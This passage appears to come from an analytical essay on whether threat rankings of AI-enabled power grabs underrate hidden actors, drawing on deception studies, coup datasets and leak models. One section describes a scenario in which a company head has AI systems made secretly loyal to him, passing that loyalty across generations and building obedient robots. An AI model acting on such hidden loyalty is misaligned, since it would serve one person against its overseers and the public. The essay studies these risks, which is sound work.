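Naming the parts of a hypothesis, A, often gives it more support than naming A as a whole, because the parts remind people of possibilities they had overlooked or make them more prominent. Splitting A into parts therefore tends to raise its judged probability, and splitting its rival, B, tends to lower A's. In ordinary probability theory, neither split should make any difference.

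Suppose an analyst gives "visible leaders" a support of 8 as a single entry and 12 when he splits it into company heads, heads of state and senior officers. He gives "hidden actors" a support of 2 as a single entry and 4 when he splits it into intelligence services, covert factions and insiders. The share he gives to hidden actors then depends heavily on which categories the list splits.

| | Hidden actors in one entry | Hidden actors in three entries |
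|---|---|---|
| **Leaders in one entry** | 20% | 33% |
| **Leaders in three entries** | 14% | 25% |

Lists that name three kinds of leader and group everyone else together are like the 14% case. Splitting both sides into three seems fairer and raises the hidden actors' share to 25%, which may correct real neglect, but there is no natural place to stop splitting. If the analyst then divided intelligence services into American, British, Chinese, Israeli and Russian ones, and this doubled their support from 1.5 to 3, the hidden actors' share would rise to 31% without new evidence against any of the five. A row for "unknown actors" can grow in the same way.

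An analyst can try to tell whether a new row corrects an omission or just inflates the total by checking whether he remembered something relevant when he added it. If he adds a separate row for insiders and remembers that post-training staff can change a model's goals, he has a reason to raise the insiders' score. If he can't name anything like that, he should merge the row with its neighbours and see whether the total falls. If it does, that suggests some of the earlier total came from how the list was divided.

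*Support Theory* reports that people's estimates for the parts of a category add up to more than their estimate for the whole, but that the excess is smaller when they judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities. Asking how many of 100 imaginary coups each group would lead might therefore reduce the excess. It would not stop people from neglecting missing categories, since participants in the car experiments did so even though they were dividing up 100 failures.

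### Which threats reach the analyst

Even an analyst with no availability bias will underrate an actor if his sources rarely report on it. A reader can correct for a newspaper's heavy coverage of homicides, but only if he has some idea of what the newspaper leaves out. Kaplan's list of jihadist plots, for instance, could not include a plot that nobody exposed.

Commercial incentives can have a similar effect. In *A Tale of Two Cybers* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay compared cybersecurity firms' public reports on hacking campaigns with those of independent research centres and found that the firms neglected attacks on civil society. The firms investigate only some threats and publish only some of what they find. Their reports help to advertise their services, so they have reason to concentrate on sophisticated attacks against prominent victims. Activists and charities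 can rarely afford those services. Scholars who use the commercial reports as data therefore get a distorted picture of who is under attack.

This kind of selection can also favour hidden actors. Many of the most sophisticated hacking groups work for intelligence services, so commercial reports may cover foreign spies more than their share of all attacks justifies. Banerjee and Aarne's ranking puts nation-states first partly because of their record of past operations, which also depends on which operations someone chose to publish. Insiders may get too little coverage if companies prefer to deal with them quietly.

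An experiment could separate the two kinds of bias. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same facts about a fictional agency's access, staff and resources, and also give one group news stories that only repeated those facts. If that group scored the agency higher, the bias would be in the analysts' judgement. If the scores were the same, the researchers could give a third group only the public reporting such an agency would ordinarily receive. A lower score from that group would point to gaps in the sources, which adding rows to a list could not fill.

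## How denial and deception conceal means and motive

Some gaps in an analyst's sources are deliberate. Denial means keeping true information from an observer, and deception means giving the observer false or misleading information so that they reach a wrong conclusion. A general practises denial when he collects his officers' phones before a secret meeting, and deception if he also tells the defence ministry that the meeting is about pensions.

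Denial and deception usually go together, because a cover story lasts only while the facts that contradict it stay hidden. Godson and Wirtz (2000), in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, list four things that help a campaign succeed. The first is a coherent plan, which includes what the deceiver wants the observer to do once he believes the story. The second is knowing the observer well enough to judge which stories he will find plausible. The third is having channels that carry the story to him, preferably ones that seem incidental, such as a travelling academic who appears to have learned something by accident. The fourth is feedback on whether he believes the story, so that the deceiver can adjust it or call off the operation.

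All this effort goes into lowering the detection probability, d, which has three parts. Analysts notice a plotter only if they look at him, a sign reaches them, and they read it correctly:

d = P(they look) × P(a sign reaches them, if they look) × P(they read it correctly, if it reaches them)

Denial lowers the second factor, and deception mainly lowers the third. The first may be low without any effort by the plotter if nobody thinks he is worth watching.

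### India's nuclear tests of May 1998

American intelligence agencies had followed India's nuclear programme for years, but they gave no warning before India set off nuclear explosions under its Pokhran test range on 11 May 1998. The CIA (1998) said the next day that it had long known India might test and had examined the question closely in late 1995.

India knew that the United States watched it mostly through satellite photographs and intercepted communications. In 1995 American officials confronted India with satellite evidence of preparations at Pokhran, which showed India what the satellites could pick out. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a New York Times article suggesting that the disclosure may have helped India hide its later work.

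India then blocked those channels one at a time. Clark (2021) describes how crews at the range worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking spots by dawn, so that each day's photographs showed it in the same place. They put camouflage netting over the shafts, and sand and local plants over the cables. On the radio they used code words, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". India also seems to have timed the work for gaps in satellite coverage, according to analysts quoted in The Independent.

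Scientists travelled to the range in small groups under false identities and said they were going to a conference or seminar. Scientists often attend conferences, so this cover story needed little support. The United States had protested when it saw preparations in 1995, so the lack of a new protest would have suggested to India that the concealment was working.

CIA director George Tenet asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to find out what had gone wrong. Jeremiah's report is classified, but he described his findings to reporters. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Wake-up for the CIA*, he found that the agency had effectively no spies in India, that satellite data was overwhelming its analysts, and that analysts and policymakers shared an underlying assumption. According to Parry (1998), in *India, the CIA & the Bomb*, India's new ruling party had publicly declared that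 it intended to go nuclear, but the analysts assumed it wasn't serious and reassured one another of this. None of the imagery analysts responsible for India was on alert the night the first clear signs appeared.

Jeremiah's team also accepted that the preparations were hard to identify, according to the Indian newspaper DNA, which cited Tenet's memoirs. All three factors in the formula were therefore low. Jeffrey Richelson, a historian of intelligence, likewise told DNA that the failure was due partly to Indian secrecy and partly to Washington paying too little attention. The United States was also short of spies and not expecting a test, which weakens India as an example for critics of the threat rankings, who could cite it as proof that a determined actor can hide from a powerful observer.

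### Supporting what the observer already believes

Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception at Tufts University, tried to count how often deception works by studying 168 battles between 1914 and 1968. The attacker achieved strategic surprise in 61 of them. Whaley could attribute the surprise to passive security measures (secrecy without a false story) in only four of those, while deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82%. His figures appear in the introduction to a talk by two American warning specialists, Davis and Grabo, in *Deception*.

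*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) reports on 68 cases of surprise or deception from the same period, which Whaley analysed in 1969. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. No attacker had perfect security, and some fairly specific warning reached the target every time, but the surprise or deception still succeeded.

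The 91% is probably too high as a general success rate, because an attacker who finds that the enemy has seen through the deception may cancel the attack, leaving historians no battle to count. The figures also come from wars between armies with staffs to plan deceptions, and nobody has made a similar count for coups. The finding about warnings is more useful here because it suggests that analysts often have the warning sign and explain it away.

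Heuer, whose later book for CIA analysts used the fault-tree experiments, explains this with the psychology of perception. People form an impression early, while the evidence is still vague, and then fit new information into that impression. Intelligence analysts are especially prone to this because they see evidence a little at a time. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, American analysts compared each day's reports with those of the day before, and no single report was enough to change their minds. It is therefore much easier for a deceiver to support what an observer already thinks than to change it.

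Before invading Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Soviet Union needed only a simple deception to cover its troop movements. It announced a series of military exercises, and many American analysts believed the announcements because earlier ones had always been accurate. Davis and Grabo note that some reviews written after the invasion still described the exercises as if they had taken place.

Beliefs can also survive direct attempts to destroy them. During the Second World War, British intelligence secretly controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one so that the others would seem more reliable. The Germans kept trusting him no matter how blatantly suspicious his behavior was.

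An actor whom analysts already consider harmless hardly needs a false story. If they believe an intelligence agency is loyal to the government, a faction inside it only has to keep appearing loyal. A company head at the top of every ranking of power-seekers has a harder task, because analysts already suspect him when they read his explanations. This supports the charge that rankings underrate hidden actors. But preconceptions also protect famous people whom analysts consider harmless, so the protection depends on what analysts believe about an actor, not on how well known he is.

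General suspicion is a poor defense against deception. Whaley found ten cases in which the target of an attack obtained what appeared to be the attacker's detailed plans beforehand. Five sets were genuine and five were fake. The targets believed all five fakes and rejected four of the five genuine sets, so they judged only one of the ten correctly. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that suspicion can fall on the wrong evidence. Heuer's explanation is that a suspicious analyst tends to dismiss whatever doesn't fit what he already believes.

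### Why motive is cheaper to hide than means

India had to organise night shifts, netting, radio codes and false identities to conceal a few shafts in a desert. Concealing an intention may require only that the person who has it keeps quiet. Large physical means also leave traces in places the actor doesn't control, such as suppliers' records or the sky above a test range. A motive leaves a trace only when someone talks or writes about it, or acts in a way that has no innocent explanation.

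American intelligence agencies spent decades improving their satellites and sensors. Heuer judged in 1981 that this had helped them answer narrow questions but had done little to improve their estimates of intentions. Intentions were what they most needed to know. Davis and Grabo describe a warning office's main task as deciding whether an enemy intends to attack at all, and they treat the time, place and strength of the attack as secondary.

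A thorough search that finds nothing should therefore lower an actor's score for means a long way, but hardly move his score for motive.

Motive gets harder to hide when a plot needs accomplices, because the leader has to reveal his purpose to people who might report him. He can avoid this by giving them a false purpose, as the AI Futures Project's fictional company head does when he invents an inquiry. But each helper then knows about an odd request that could look suspicious later.

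Observers can also miss a motive that nobody has hidden. India's ruling party announced its nuclear ambitions, and the analysts discounted them. Israeli military intelligence doubted a peaceful statement in November 1977, when President Anwar Sadat of Egypt said he intended to visit Jerusalem. It judged that this was most likely a deception to cover preparations for an attack, but Sadat was sincere and went that month. A statement of intent is weak evidence unless the speaker would be worse off for making it falsely, because otherwise dishonest actors can make it as easily as honest ones.

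### Hidden or ignored

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament with some of his followers in 1990 and lost. The group's leaders later planned to overthrow the Japanese state, and its chemists made the nerve gas sarin. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. Police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. On 20 March 1995, the group released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

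Godson and Wirtz use Aum to illustrate how outsiders may see a cult as benign until it turns to violence for aims it has hidden even from its own rank and file. But they also note that Aum operated in Japan, Russia and the United States with little interference from the authorities. Before the Matsumoto attack, few officials in any of those countries thought a religious group might make chemical weapons. Japanese police came to suspect Aum and were preparing to raid it in March 1995, but Aum attacked the subway first.

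An actor is hidden if observers look for it but it evades them, and ignored if they could have found it but didn't look. Aum was mostly ignored, while the Indian test preparations were at least partly hidden. The two cases can be hard to tell apart because no warning comes in either. The table uses illustrative numbers for three actors, each with an 8% probability of detection.

| Actor | Analysts look | A sign reaches them | They read it correctly | d |
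|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 10% | 80% | 100% | 8% |
| Hidden by denial | 100% | 8% | 100% | 8% |
| Hidden by deception | 100% | 80% | 10% | 8% |

Doubling the attention analysts give the ignored actor raises the probability of detecting him to 16%. More attention doesn't help detect the other two, because analysts are already looking at them. Analysts need a new source of information that the actor using denial hasn't blocked. They may already have the information they need to detect the actor using deception, but someone has to reread it with a different explanation in mind.

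Watching more closely is the easiest remedy for any one ignored actor, but watching all of them is much more work. Almost none of the many small religious groups make nerve gas, so a government that watched them all closely would mostly be spying on harmless people. The Matsumoto attack was a better starting point than any group's beliefs, because it showed that someone in Japan could make sarin. Investigators could have asked who was able to make it.

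Several of the actors whom the AI rankings neglect are more ignored than hidden. Employers could closely watch the staff who handle a model's post-training and the officials who buy military software. Outside researchers seldom discuss these people, but it took no deception to keep them out of the discussion. If this is most of what is wrong with the rankings, researchers could correct much of it by considering more kinds of people. But a disciplined faction inside a secret service would remain hard to observe even if researchers gave it more thought.

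### Applying the steps to AI

A classified AI programme can rely almost entirely on denial. Observers expect such a programme to be secret, so they learn nothing about its purpose from its secrecy. An agency building tools for a coup and one building tools for ordinary espionage would both refuse to discuss them.

A company with an undisclosed internal model is in a similar position, although it has more sources of information to control. Outsiders rely on its product releases, published test results and public statements, and it can withhold all three without lying. If asked why a release is delayed, it can say that it is still testing the model for safety or protecting trade secrets. These explanations are good cover stories because they are often true. Former employees, chip suppliers and electricity use are harder to control, but chip suppliers and electricity use reveal how much computing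 a company does and very little about its purpose.

A company or ministry that has reported its capabilities truthfully for years has earned some trust, but it would also be more likely to get away with one important lie. The Soviet announcement of exercises in 1968 was convincing because earlier announcements had been accurate. Analysts can reasonably rely on a record of honesty for routine claims, but a claim on which control of a government depends needs a separate check.

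Public commitments are weak evidence of good intentions when they are easy to make, because plotters have reason to make them too. Suppose that 5% of a group of AI developers are plotting, and that 95% of both plotters and honest developers would sign a promise never to misuse their systems. A signature then leaves the probability that a developer is plotting at 5%. Now suppose that the promise also gives outside inspectors access to the developer's internal systems, and that only 20% of plotters would sign it. If 95% of honest developers still would, a signature lowers the probability to about 1.1%. These numbers are illustrative, and a plotter who is confident of fooling the inspectors would sign anyway.

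### What limits a deception

Deception takes discipline and resources, which small secret groups often lack. Godson and Wirtz argue that criminal and terrorist organisations depend on denial to survive but rarely have the time and resources for an effective deception campaign, although Colombian traffickers and Mafia families have sometimes managed one. A covert faction of a few officers would likewise have to depend mostly on silence. Governments are much better equipped, and authoritarian ones regularly use denial and deception to rule. The actors best able to sustain a complicated false story are therefore often heads of state and large organisations, which the rankings already include. Intelligence agencies have the same advantage and more practice at deception.

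A government that lies often is less likely to be believed. Davis and Grabo point out that Soviet denials about missiles in Cuba in 1962 carried some weight only because the Soviet Union rarely lied directly to the American president. They call the secrecy around the shipments a masterpiece because no specific leak revealed the plan or the cargoes below deck. American reconnaissance aircraft still photographed the missile sites.

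Each additional channel of observation makes a false story harder to sustain. If each channel independently has a 20% chance of exposing it, the story has an 80% chance of surviving one channel, a 33% chance of surviving five and an 11% chance of surviving ten. If analysts explain away half of the contradictions, each channel's chance of exposing the story falls to 10%, and the story has a 35% chance of surviving ten channels.

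Real channels are rarely independent, and more information can make analysts worse off. Heuer cites research showing that extra information generally made people more confident but no more accurate, because they interpreted it to fit what they already thought. A new channel is most useful when the deceiver doesn't know about it or can't reach it. Once the Indians knew what American satellites could see, more photographs of the same kind might only have reassured the analysts. A single informant among the crews at Pokhran could have told them what the night work was for.

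## What past coups show about plotters nobody was watching

Past coups are a rough test of whether rankings underrate hidden actors. If presidents and generals have led nearly all of them, a list of heads of state and senior officers is about right, at least for coups that did not rely on AI. The list probably leaves out a lot of risk if many of the leaders held no such office.

Political scientists have identified the leaders of several hundred coup attempts since 1950. They usually recorded each leader's rank or office, but not whether anyone suspected him beforehand. The data can therefore show how often colonels and captains lead coups, but only individual cases can show how much those leaders surprised observers.

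### Coups by rank and position

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh sorted the coup attempts of 1950 to 2000 by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually led coups from the top. Majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units, led coups from the middle, while captains, sergeants and others of low rank led coups from the bottom. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) reports that Singh counted 471 attempts, of which 238 succeeded, and that 197 came from the middle or the bottom. *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023) notes that Singh did not classify another 118 by rank, because he could not identify the leaders or because officers of several levels had acted together. That leaves about 156 from the top.

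Singh found that a coup's chance of success rises with the rank of its leaders. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, sets out Singh's explanation. Most officers are not part of the plot and have to choose a side quickly. They tend to join the side they expect to win, whatever they think of its politics, so the plotters have to convince them that the outcome is already settled. A general who claims that the whole army is behind him is easier to believe than a captain who does. Orbach thinks the theory is broadly right but criticises the evidence. Singh's data begin in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and seven of his eight detailed case studies come from Ghana.

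A newer dataset, *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023), covers more years and has fewer gaps. It identifies the leaders of 452 of 474 coup attempts between 1950 and 2020. Albrecht and colleagues sorted 477 military coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 by the leaders' political position. Their "elite officers" are defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the army, navy or air force, and members of ruling juntas. They call all other officers "combat officers", including generals who have no part in government.

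| | Share of attempts | Success rate | Share of successful coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorted by rank** | | | |
| Senior officers | 46% | about 64% | about 59% |
| Mid-ranking and junior officers | 47% | 36% | about 34% |
| Civilians | 8% | about 50% | about 8% |
| **Sorted by political position** | | | |
| Elite officers | 40% | 76% | 64% |
| Combat officers | 60% | 29% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. In the rank-based data, the success rate for senior officers is also calculated, on the assumption that half of all attempts succeeded.

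Both ways of sorting show that officers below the top led about half or more of all attempts and roughly a third of the successful ones. This is the best statistical support for the claim that rankings underrate less visible actors. An analyst in 1950 who worried only about senior officers would have missed about two-fifths of the successful coups of the next seven decades, including the few that civilians led.

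The support from past coups is weaker than it looks, partly because the AI lists already name "military officials", which includes colonels. Armies also have far more captains and colonels than generals, so although lower-ranking officers have been a large threat as a group, each one has been a small threat.

Coups by plotters nobody was watching may also belong mostly to the past. In the rank-based data, coups by junior officers have been very rare since the 1980s and coups by mid-ranking officers since the late 1990s, while senior officers have continued to attempt at least one a year. Eschenauer-Engler suggests that foreign governments now condemn coups more strongly, so plotters need to look legitimate, which is harder for someone outside the chain of command. Albrecht and colleagues seem to find the opposite, since they count combat officers as the leaders of 36 of the 54 attempts since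 2000, a higher share than before. At least some of the conflict arises because the rank-based data class generals outside government as senior officers, while Albrecht and colleagues class them as combat officers. This difference affects 51 coups. Generals have therefore become more prominent among coup leaders, but not necessarily generals whom people saw as part of the country's leadership.

Neither dataset captures people who stay in the background well. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre count someone as a leader if he visibly led the attempt on the day, for example by announcing it on the radio, ordering arrests or commanding troops. They acknowledge that public sources cannot show who helped in secret. An intelligence chief who planned a coup and let a general announce it would therefore not appear as a leader.

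This problem was more obvious in another dataset, which listed Alphonse Alley as the leader of the 1967 coup in Benin. A major and a captain had led the coup, and Alley became president as a result. The dataset also credited the 1960 coup in the Congo to President Joseph Kasavubu alone, leaving out Joseph Mobutu, the army's chief of staff. The Benin error shifted credit from junior officers to someone with a higher title. If historians often made this mistake, visible leaders would look more dangerous than they were.

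Nearly three-quarters of all coup attempts have taken place in dictatorships, according to the political scientist Timoneda, so this history is a less reliable guide to the democracies where many of the leading AI companies operate.

### Leaders who overthrow their own governments

Coup datasets usually leave out power grabs by people who are already in charge. In a self-coup, a sitting leader suddenly and illegally weakens the other institutions of government to keep or extend his power. In April 1992, for example, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru sent troops to shut Congress and suspended the constitution.

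Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, after finding that earlier sources disagreed considerably about what counts as one. He left out leaders who gradually dismantled the checks on their power. *Incumbent takeovers* introduces a broader dataset that goes back to 1918, includes gradual cases, and lists 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries. Many of those leaders must have done it more than once.

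These figures favour the view that the most visible people are the most dangerous. There have been over 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year) since 1950, according to *coups and regimes*, an analysis of coup attempts. Dividing 147 self-coups by that number gives a yearly risk of about 1.2% from each head of government. Officers below the senior ranks made about 211 coup attempts over nearly the same period. That is a yearly risk of about 1.8% per country, but it was spread across thousands of officers, so the head of government was far more likely to attempt a power grab than any particular colonel.

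Including self-coups also reduces the share of successful seizures of power led by officers below the senior ranks, from a third to about a fifth if all 147 self-coups had succeeded. Some failed, such as President Pedro Castillo's attempt in Peru in December 2022, so the true share is somewhere in between. An analyst who ranked heads of state and generals first would have had the order right, but giving everyone else only a few per cent would have been too low.

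Self-coups may also do more lasting damage. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis by Zhu Qi, finds that leaders who stage self-coups tend to stay in power longer than leaders who take office through a coup.

Even a self-coup can involve hidden actors. Fujimori's adviser Vladimiro Montesinos controlled Peru's intelligence service without formally heading it, and he helped secure the army's support for the 1992 self-coup. In a count of self-coups, the whole event is attributed to Fujimori.

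### Whom observers suspected

Many people expected a coup in Chile in 1973, but few expected General Augusto Pinochet to lead it. A tank regiment had rebelled in June, and Pinochet had helped the army's commander, General Carlos Prats, put the rebellion down. When Prats resigned in August, he recommended Pinochet as his successor, and President Salvador Allende appointed him, believing he was loyal to the constitution. The coup came 19 days later, on 11 September. That morning, according to several accounts, Allende worried that the plotters had taken Pinochet prisoner.

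The CIA knew in 1973 that Chilean naval officers were plotting a coup. But in the daily brief for President Nixon on 11 September, the day of the coup, its analysts still thought that the Chilean military might lack a coordinated plan. The US government declassified the brief in 2023.

It is unclear how long Pinochet had been hiding his plans. He later claimed to have prepared the coup well in advance. The navy and air force commanders who recruited him said he committed only two days before it, when the navy's leader sent him a note asking for his answer. If they were right, an informant in Pinochet's office in August would have found no plot to report, and Pinochet would be an example of the opportunist Forethought describes.

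Chile is therefore stronger evidence against judging people by their reputations than against judging them by their positions. The army was the largest service, so its commander could do more than anyone else to make a coup succeed or fail. An analyst who looked only at the powers of the office would have put Pinochet near the top of the list from the day he was appointed.

Libya in 1969 is a better example of plotters whom hardly anyone was watching. Eschenauer-Engler contrasts it with a coup in Brazil that year, in which the three heads of the armed forces replaced an ailing president. Muammar Gaddafi was a barely known army captain, and his fellow plotters were also junior officers. Many Libyans and foreign diplomats expected a coup, but from senior officers around Colonel Abdul Aziz al-Shalhi, whose family was influential at court.

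On 1 September, while King Idris was in Turkey for medical treatment, about 70 young officers and soldiers took control of Benghazi within a few hours. Other army units soon joined them. Some officers are said to have gone along because they assumed the coup was Shalhi's. The plotters did not have to invent this story, since observers already believed it, and the new rulers did not name their leader at first. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, this confusion would have helped Gaddafi a great deal, because a coup led by a colonel would have seemed more likely to succeed than one led by a captain.

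Gaddafi's coup in Libya supports the claim that an unknown group can beat the obvious candidates. But a list of threats that named "the army" would have included him. Only observers who had narrowed the threat to senior officers would have missed him.

South Korea's 1979 coup began on 26 October, when Kim Jae-gyu, the head of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency, shot and killed President Park Chung-hee at dinner. The investigation went to Major General Chun Doo-hwan, who ran the Defense Security Command, the army's counterintelligence agency. Leading the investigation gave Chun power over Kim's agency, previously the main rival to his own, and a legal reason to arrest almost anyone.

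On 12 December, Chun had his men arrest his superior, General Jeong Seung-hwa, the army chief of staff, before the acting civilian leadership had approved it. Jeong had been in a nearby building on the night of the murder. Other members of Hanahoe, a secret society of army officers, helped Chun by bringing troops into Seoul, including some from near the border with North Korea. Chun's agency could also listen to the army's telephone lines, so he knew what the commanders loyal to Jeong were planning. The American ambassador, William Gleysteen, cabled Washington that the country had been through "a coup in all but name". Chun took over the Korean Central Intelligence Agency in April 1980 and became president in September.

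Chun was well known and already under suspicion. An inquiry in 1973 had uncovered part of Hanahoe, his secret faction, and Jeong was reportedly about to transfer him to a remote post. But his opponents did not fully know how many officers would obey him instead of their commanders. The rank-based data would list him simply as a senior officer, although his power came largely from an intelligence agency and Hanahoe. Counts by rank may therefore include other intelligence chiefs and secret factions without identifying them as such.

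Propaganda Due, or P2, was a secret Masonic lodge in Italy led by the businessman Licio Gelli. In March 1981, magistrates investigating the banker Michele Sindona sent police to search Gelli's properties, where they found a list of 962 names. The list included the heads of Italy's military and civilian intelligence services, as well as generals, members of parliament, government ministers and Silvio Berlusconi, who later became prime minister. The government published the list in May and resigned within days. Parliament dissolved the lodge the following year.

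The lodge's existence was not a complete secret, since Gelli had given an interview to a national newspaper in 1980, but the public and much of the government did not know who belonged to it. An intelligence service was unlikely to warn them because its own director was on the membership list. Magistrates discovered who the members were while investigating something else.

P2 never took power, and Italians still disagree about whether it meant to. A plan police found among Gelli's papers was mainly about gaining influence over political parties, newspapers and trade unions. A parliamentary inquiry treated the lodge as a serious threat to democracy, but a court later cleared its members of political conspiracy. Many members may have joined to advance their careers. The case shows that a secret network can reach the top of several intelligence services at once, but not that such a network can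 seize a state or that most of P2's members would have helped it do so.

### Why the record is incomplete

Chile, Libya, South Korea and P2 are famous partly because they surprised people, so they cannot show how often plotters surprise people. To measure that, researchers would need a random sample of coups and a record of whom diplomats, intelligence agencies and the threatened government suspected before each one. They would also need to know how many suspects never attempted anything. Otherwise they might find that observers had suspected 80% of coup leaders and not notice that the same observers had suspected almost every general in the country. The main coup datasets contain no such records.

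Even a complete list of coups would be a biased sample of plots, because plotters choose whether to go ahead. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as their chances of success justify the risk of execution. The success rate of coups would then reflect how much risk plotters were willing to take much more than how strong the government was.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect the comparison by rank. Suppose that a plotter gains G if the coup succeeds and loses L if it fails. He should act only if his probability of success, p, is high enough that the expected gain is larger than the expected loss:

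pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L / (G + L)

If a captain would gain twice as much from success as he would lose from failure, he should act whenever his chance of success is above one in three. A general who is already comfortable might lose twice as much from failure as he would gain from success, so he should wait until his chance is above two in three. These numbers are illustrative, but they would produce success rates close to the recorded ones even if captains and generals were equally good at organising coups. Junior officers' low success rate is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they are less able to carry out a coup. Singh's explanation, that generals find it easier to convince other officers, could also be true.

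Real plotters do not always judge their chances this well. *coups and regimes* lists 13 coup attempts in Venezuela, all of which failed. If each had a one-in-three chance of success, 13 failures in a row would happen about 0.5% of the time. Capozza also says that the success rate has barely changed as coups have become rarer, but Pew Research Center (2017) reported that the rate had fallen and that only a quarter of the 24 attempts since 2010 had succeeded.

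Abandoned plots are much harder to count, and historians know about the following two because somebody eventually talked. In the early 1930s the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of mid-ranking Japanese officers, planned to kill the country's political leaders with bombers and poison gas. Orbach explains that its members backed off twice, once it became clear that senior generals had withdrawn their support or were about to resist. In December 1970, followers of the Italian fascist Junio Valerio Borghese entered the interior ministry in Rome, but he called off the coup the same night. The public learned about it from a newspaper three months later.

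Suppose that 100 secret factions form, 80 give up without acting and leave no record, and 7 of the remaining 20 succeed. The recorded success rate would be 35%, but only 7% of the factions would have taken power. Unrecorded plots therefore mean that hidden plotting is more common and less often successful than it appears, but they do not change the number of successful coups. They matter less to an analyst who wants to know who ends up in power than to one who wants to know who is plotting.

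A successful takeover could go unrecorded only if it seemed to leave the old government in place. Albrecht and colleagues count only overt attempts, and they dropped some reported coups partly because they could not verify who the plotters were. Both rules are sensible for a dataset, but they exclude the best-hidden actors by definition. If P2 had gained control of the Italian government without removing anyone from office, the takeover would not have counted as a coup.

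Researchers disagree even about coups that happened in public. Albrecht and colleagues revised a widely used list by the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. The two lists have almost the same total, 477 and 475, but Albrecht and colleagues removed 34 events and added 37. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois counts 943 events between 1945 and 2019, using a broader definition that covers attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government. A later update to its data, the *Cline Center Coup D'état Project Dataset* by Peyton, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2020), added 67 events, 47 of which came from checking another team's list. Because compilers copy from one another, the overlap between their lists would be a poor basis for a capture-recapture estimate of how many events they have all missed.

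The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, tries to record some of the plotting that lists of coup attempts miss. It counts 530 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 210 succeeded, and separately lists plots that the authorities discovered and coups that somebody alleged. These extra categories can show that there was more plotting than the attempts alone suggest, but not how much more, because they omit plots that were quietly abandoned and the number of discovered plots depends on how hard each government was looking.

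Governments also invent plots to justify attacking their opponents. In January 1986 the president of South Yemen claimed that he had stopped a coup. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre removed the event from their data because several sources indicated that there had been no attempt and that the president was the aggressor. They also removed a supposed attempt in Sierra Leone in December 1992 because no independent source confirmed it. An analyst who counted every alleged plot would be relying partly on accusations by visible leaders, which would make hidden conspirators look more common.

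### The need for followers

All of these plotters needed other people. Gaddafi had about 70, Chun needed officers who would bring their units into Seoul, and Pinochet relied on the whole army. Each extra person made the plot more capable but also more likely to leak. If, for illustration, each member independently had a 1% chance of giving the plot away, a group of 70 would have about an even chance of keeping its secret, and a group of 962, the size of P2, would have almost none. P2 probably lasted as long as it did because most members knew too little to reveal much.

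Secrecy helps plotters mainly before the coup begins. After that, they need obedience from many people they could not safely recruit beforehand, so rank matters more. In February 1936, lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo and murdered several political and military leaders. Yet they became timid whenever they met a senior officer, according to Orbach. The emperor ordered the army to suppress them, their allies among the generals withdrew their support, and by the fourth day their own soldiers were deserting.

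The higher success rate of senior officers was observed in coups where somebody had to persuade soldiers to obey, so it may be a poor guide to a coup in which AI systems do the soldiers' work.

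## What AI makes easier and harder to hide

Replacing soldiers with AI systems would affect a plot's secrecy as well as its chance of success. The plotter would have fewer people around him who might report him, but he would need chips, electricity and buildings, which Gaddafi's 70 followers did not need.

### Replacing accomplices

Forethought points out that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers, civil servants and engineers can refuse orders they think are wrong, and this has been an important check on power throughout history. AI systems could take over their jobs and obey one person. In one of Forethought's examples, a company head replaces his engineers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes that loyalty on to the next. Some of these systems eventually design army robots that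 also obey him, and nobody else needs to know about the scheme at any stage.

AI could also make it easier to build weapons in secret. Assembling a private army now takes many people and a long time, so the authorities would notice and shut it down. Forethought thinks that if AI systems could do the design and factory work, a small group could build a force quickly without involving anyone else. The group could then attempt a coup even in a country whose armed forces had not adopted AI weapons.

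### How much a smaller group reduces leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out a simple model of how secrets leak, mainly to test claims such as that NASA faked the Moon landings. Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has a probability p of exposing it in any one year. Over t years:

P(exposure) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a given year. Grimes uses it as the average number of leaks per year, and the exponential converts that average into the chance of at least one leak over the whole period. The model covers deliberate and accidental leaks by the people involved, but not discovery by outsiders.

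Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that. PRISM, with up to 30,000 people over six years, gave 4.09 in a million. Tuskegee gave almost the same figure, but the FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest value for his main results to be generous to the conspirators.

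The table uses his formula to calculate the chance of exposure over five years.

| People who know | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 9.6% | 97% |
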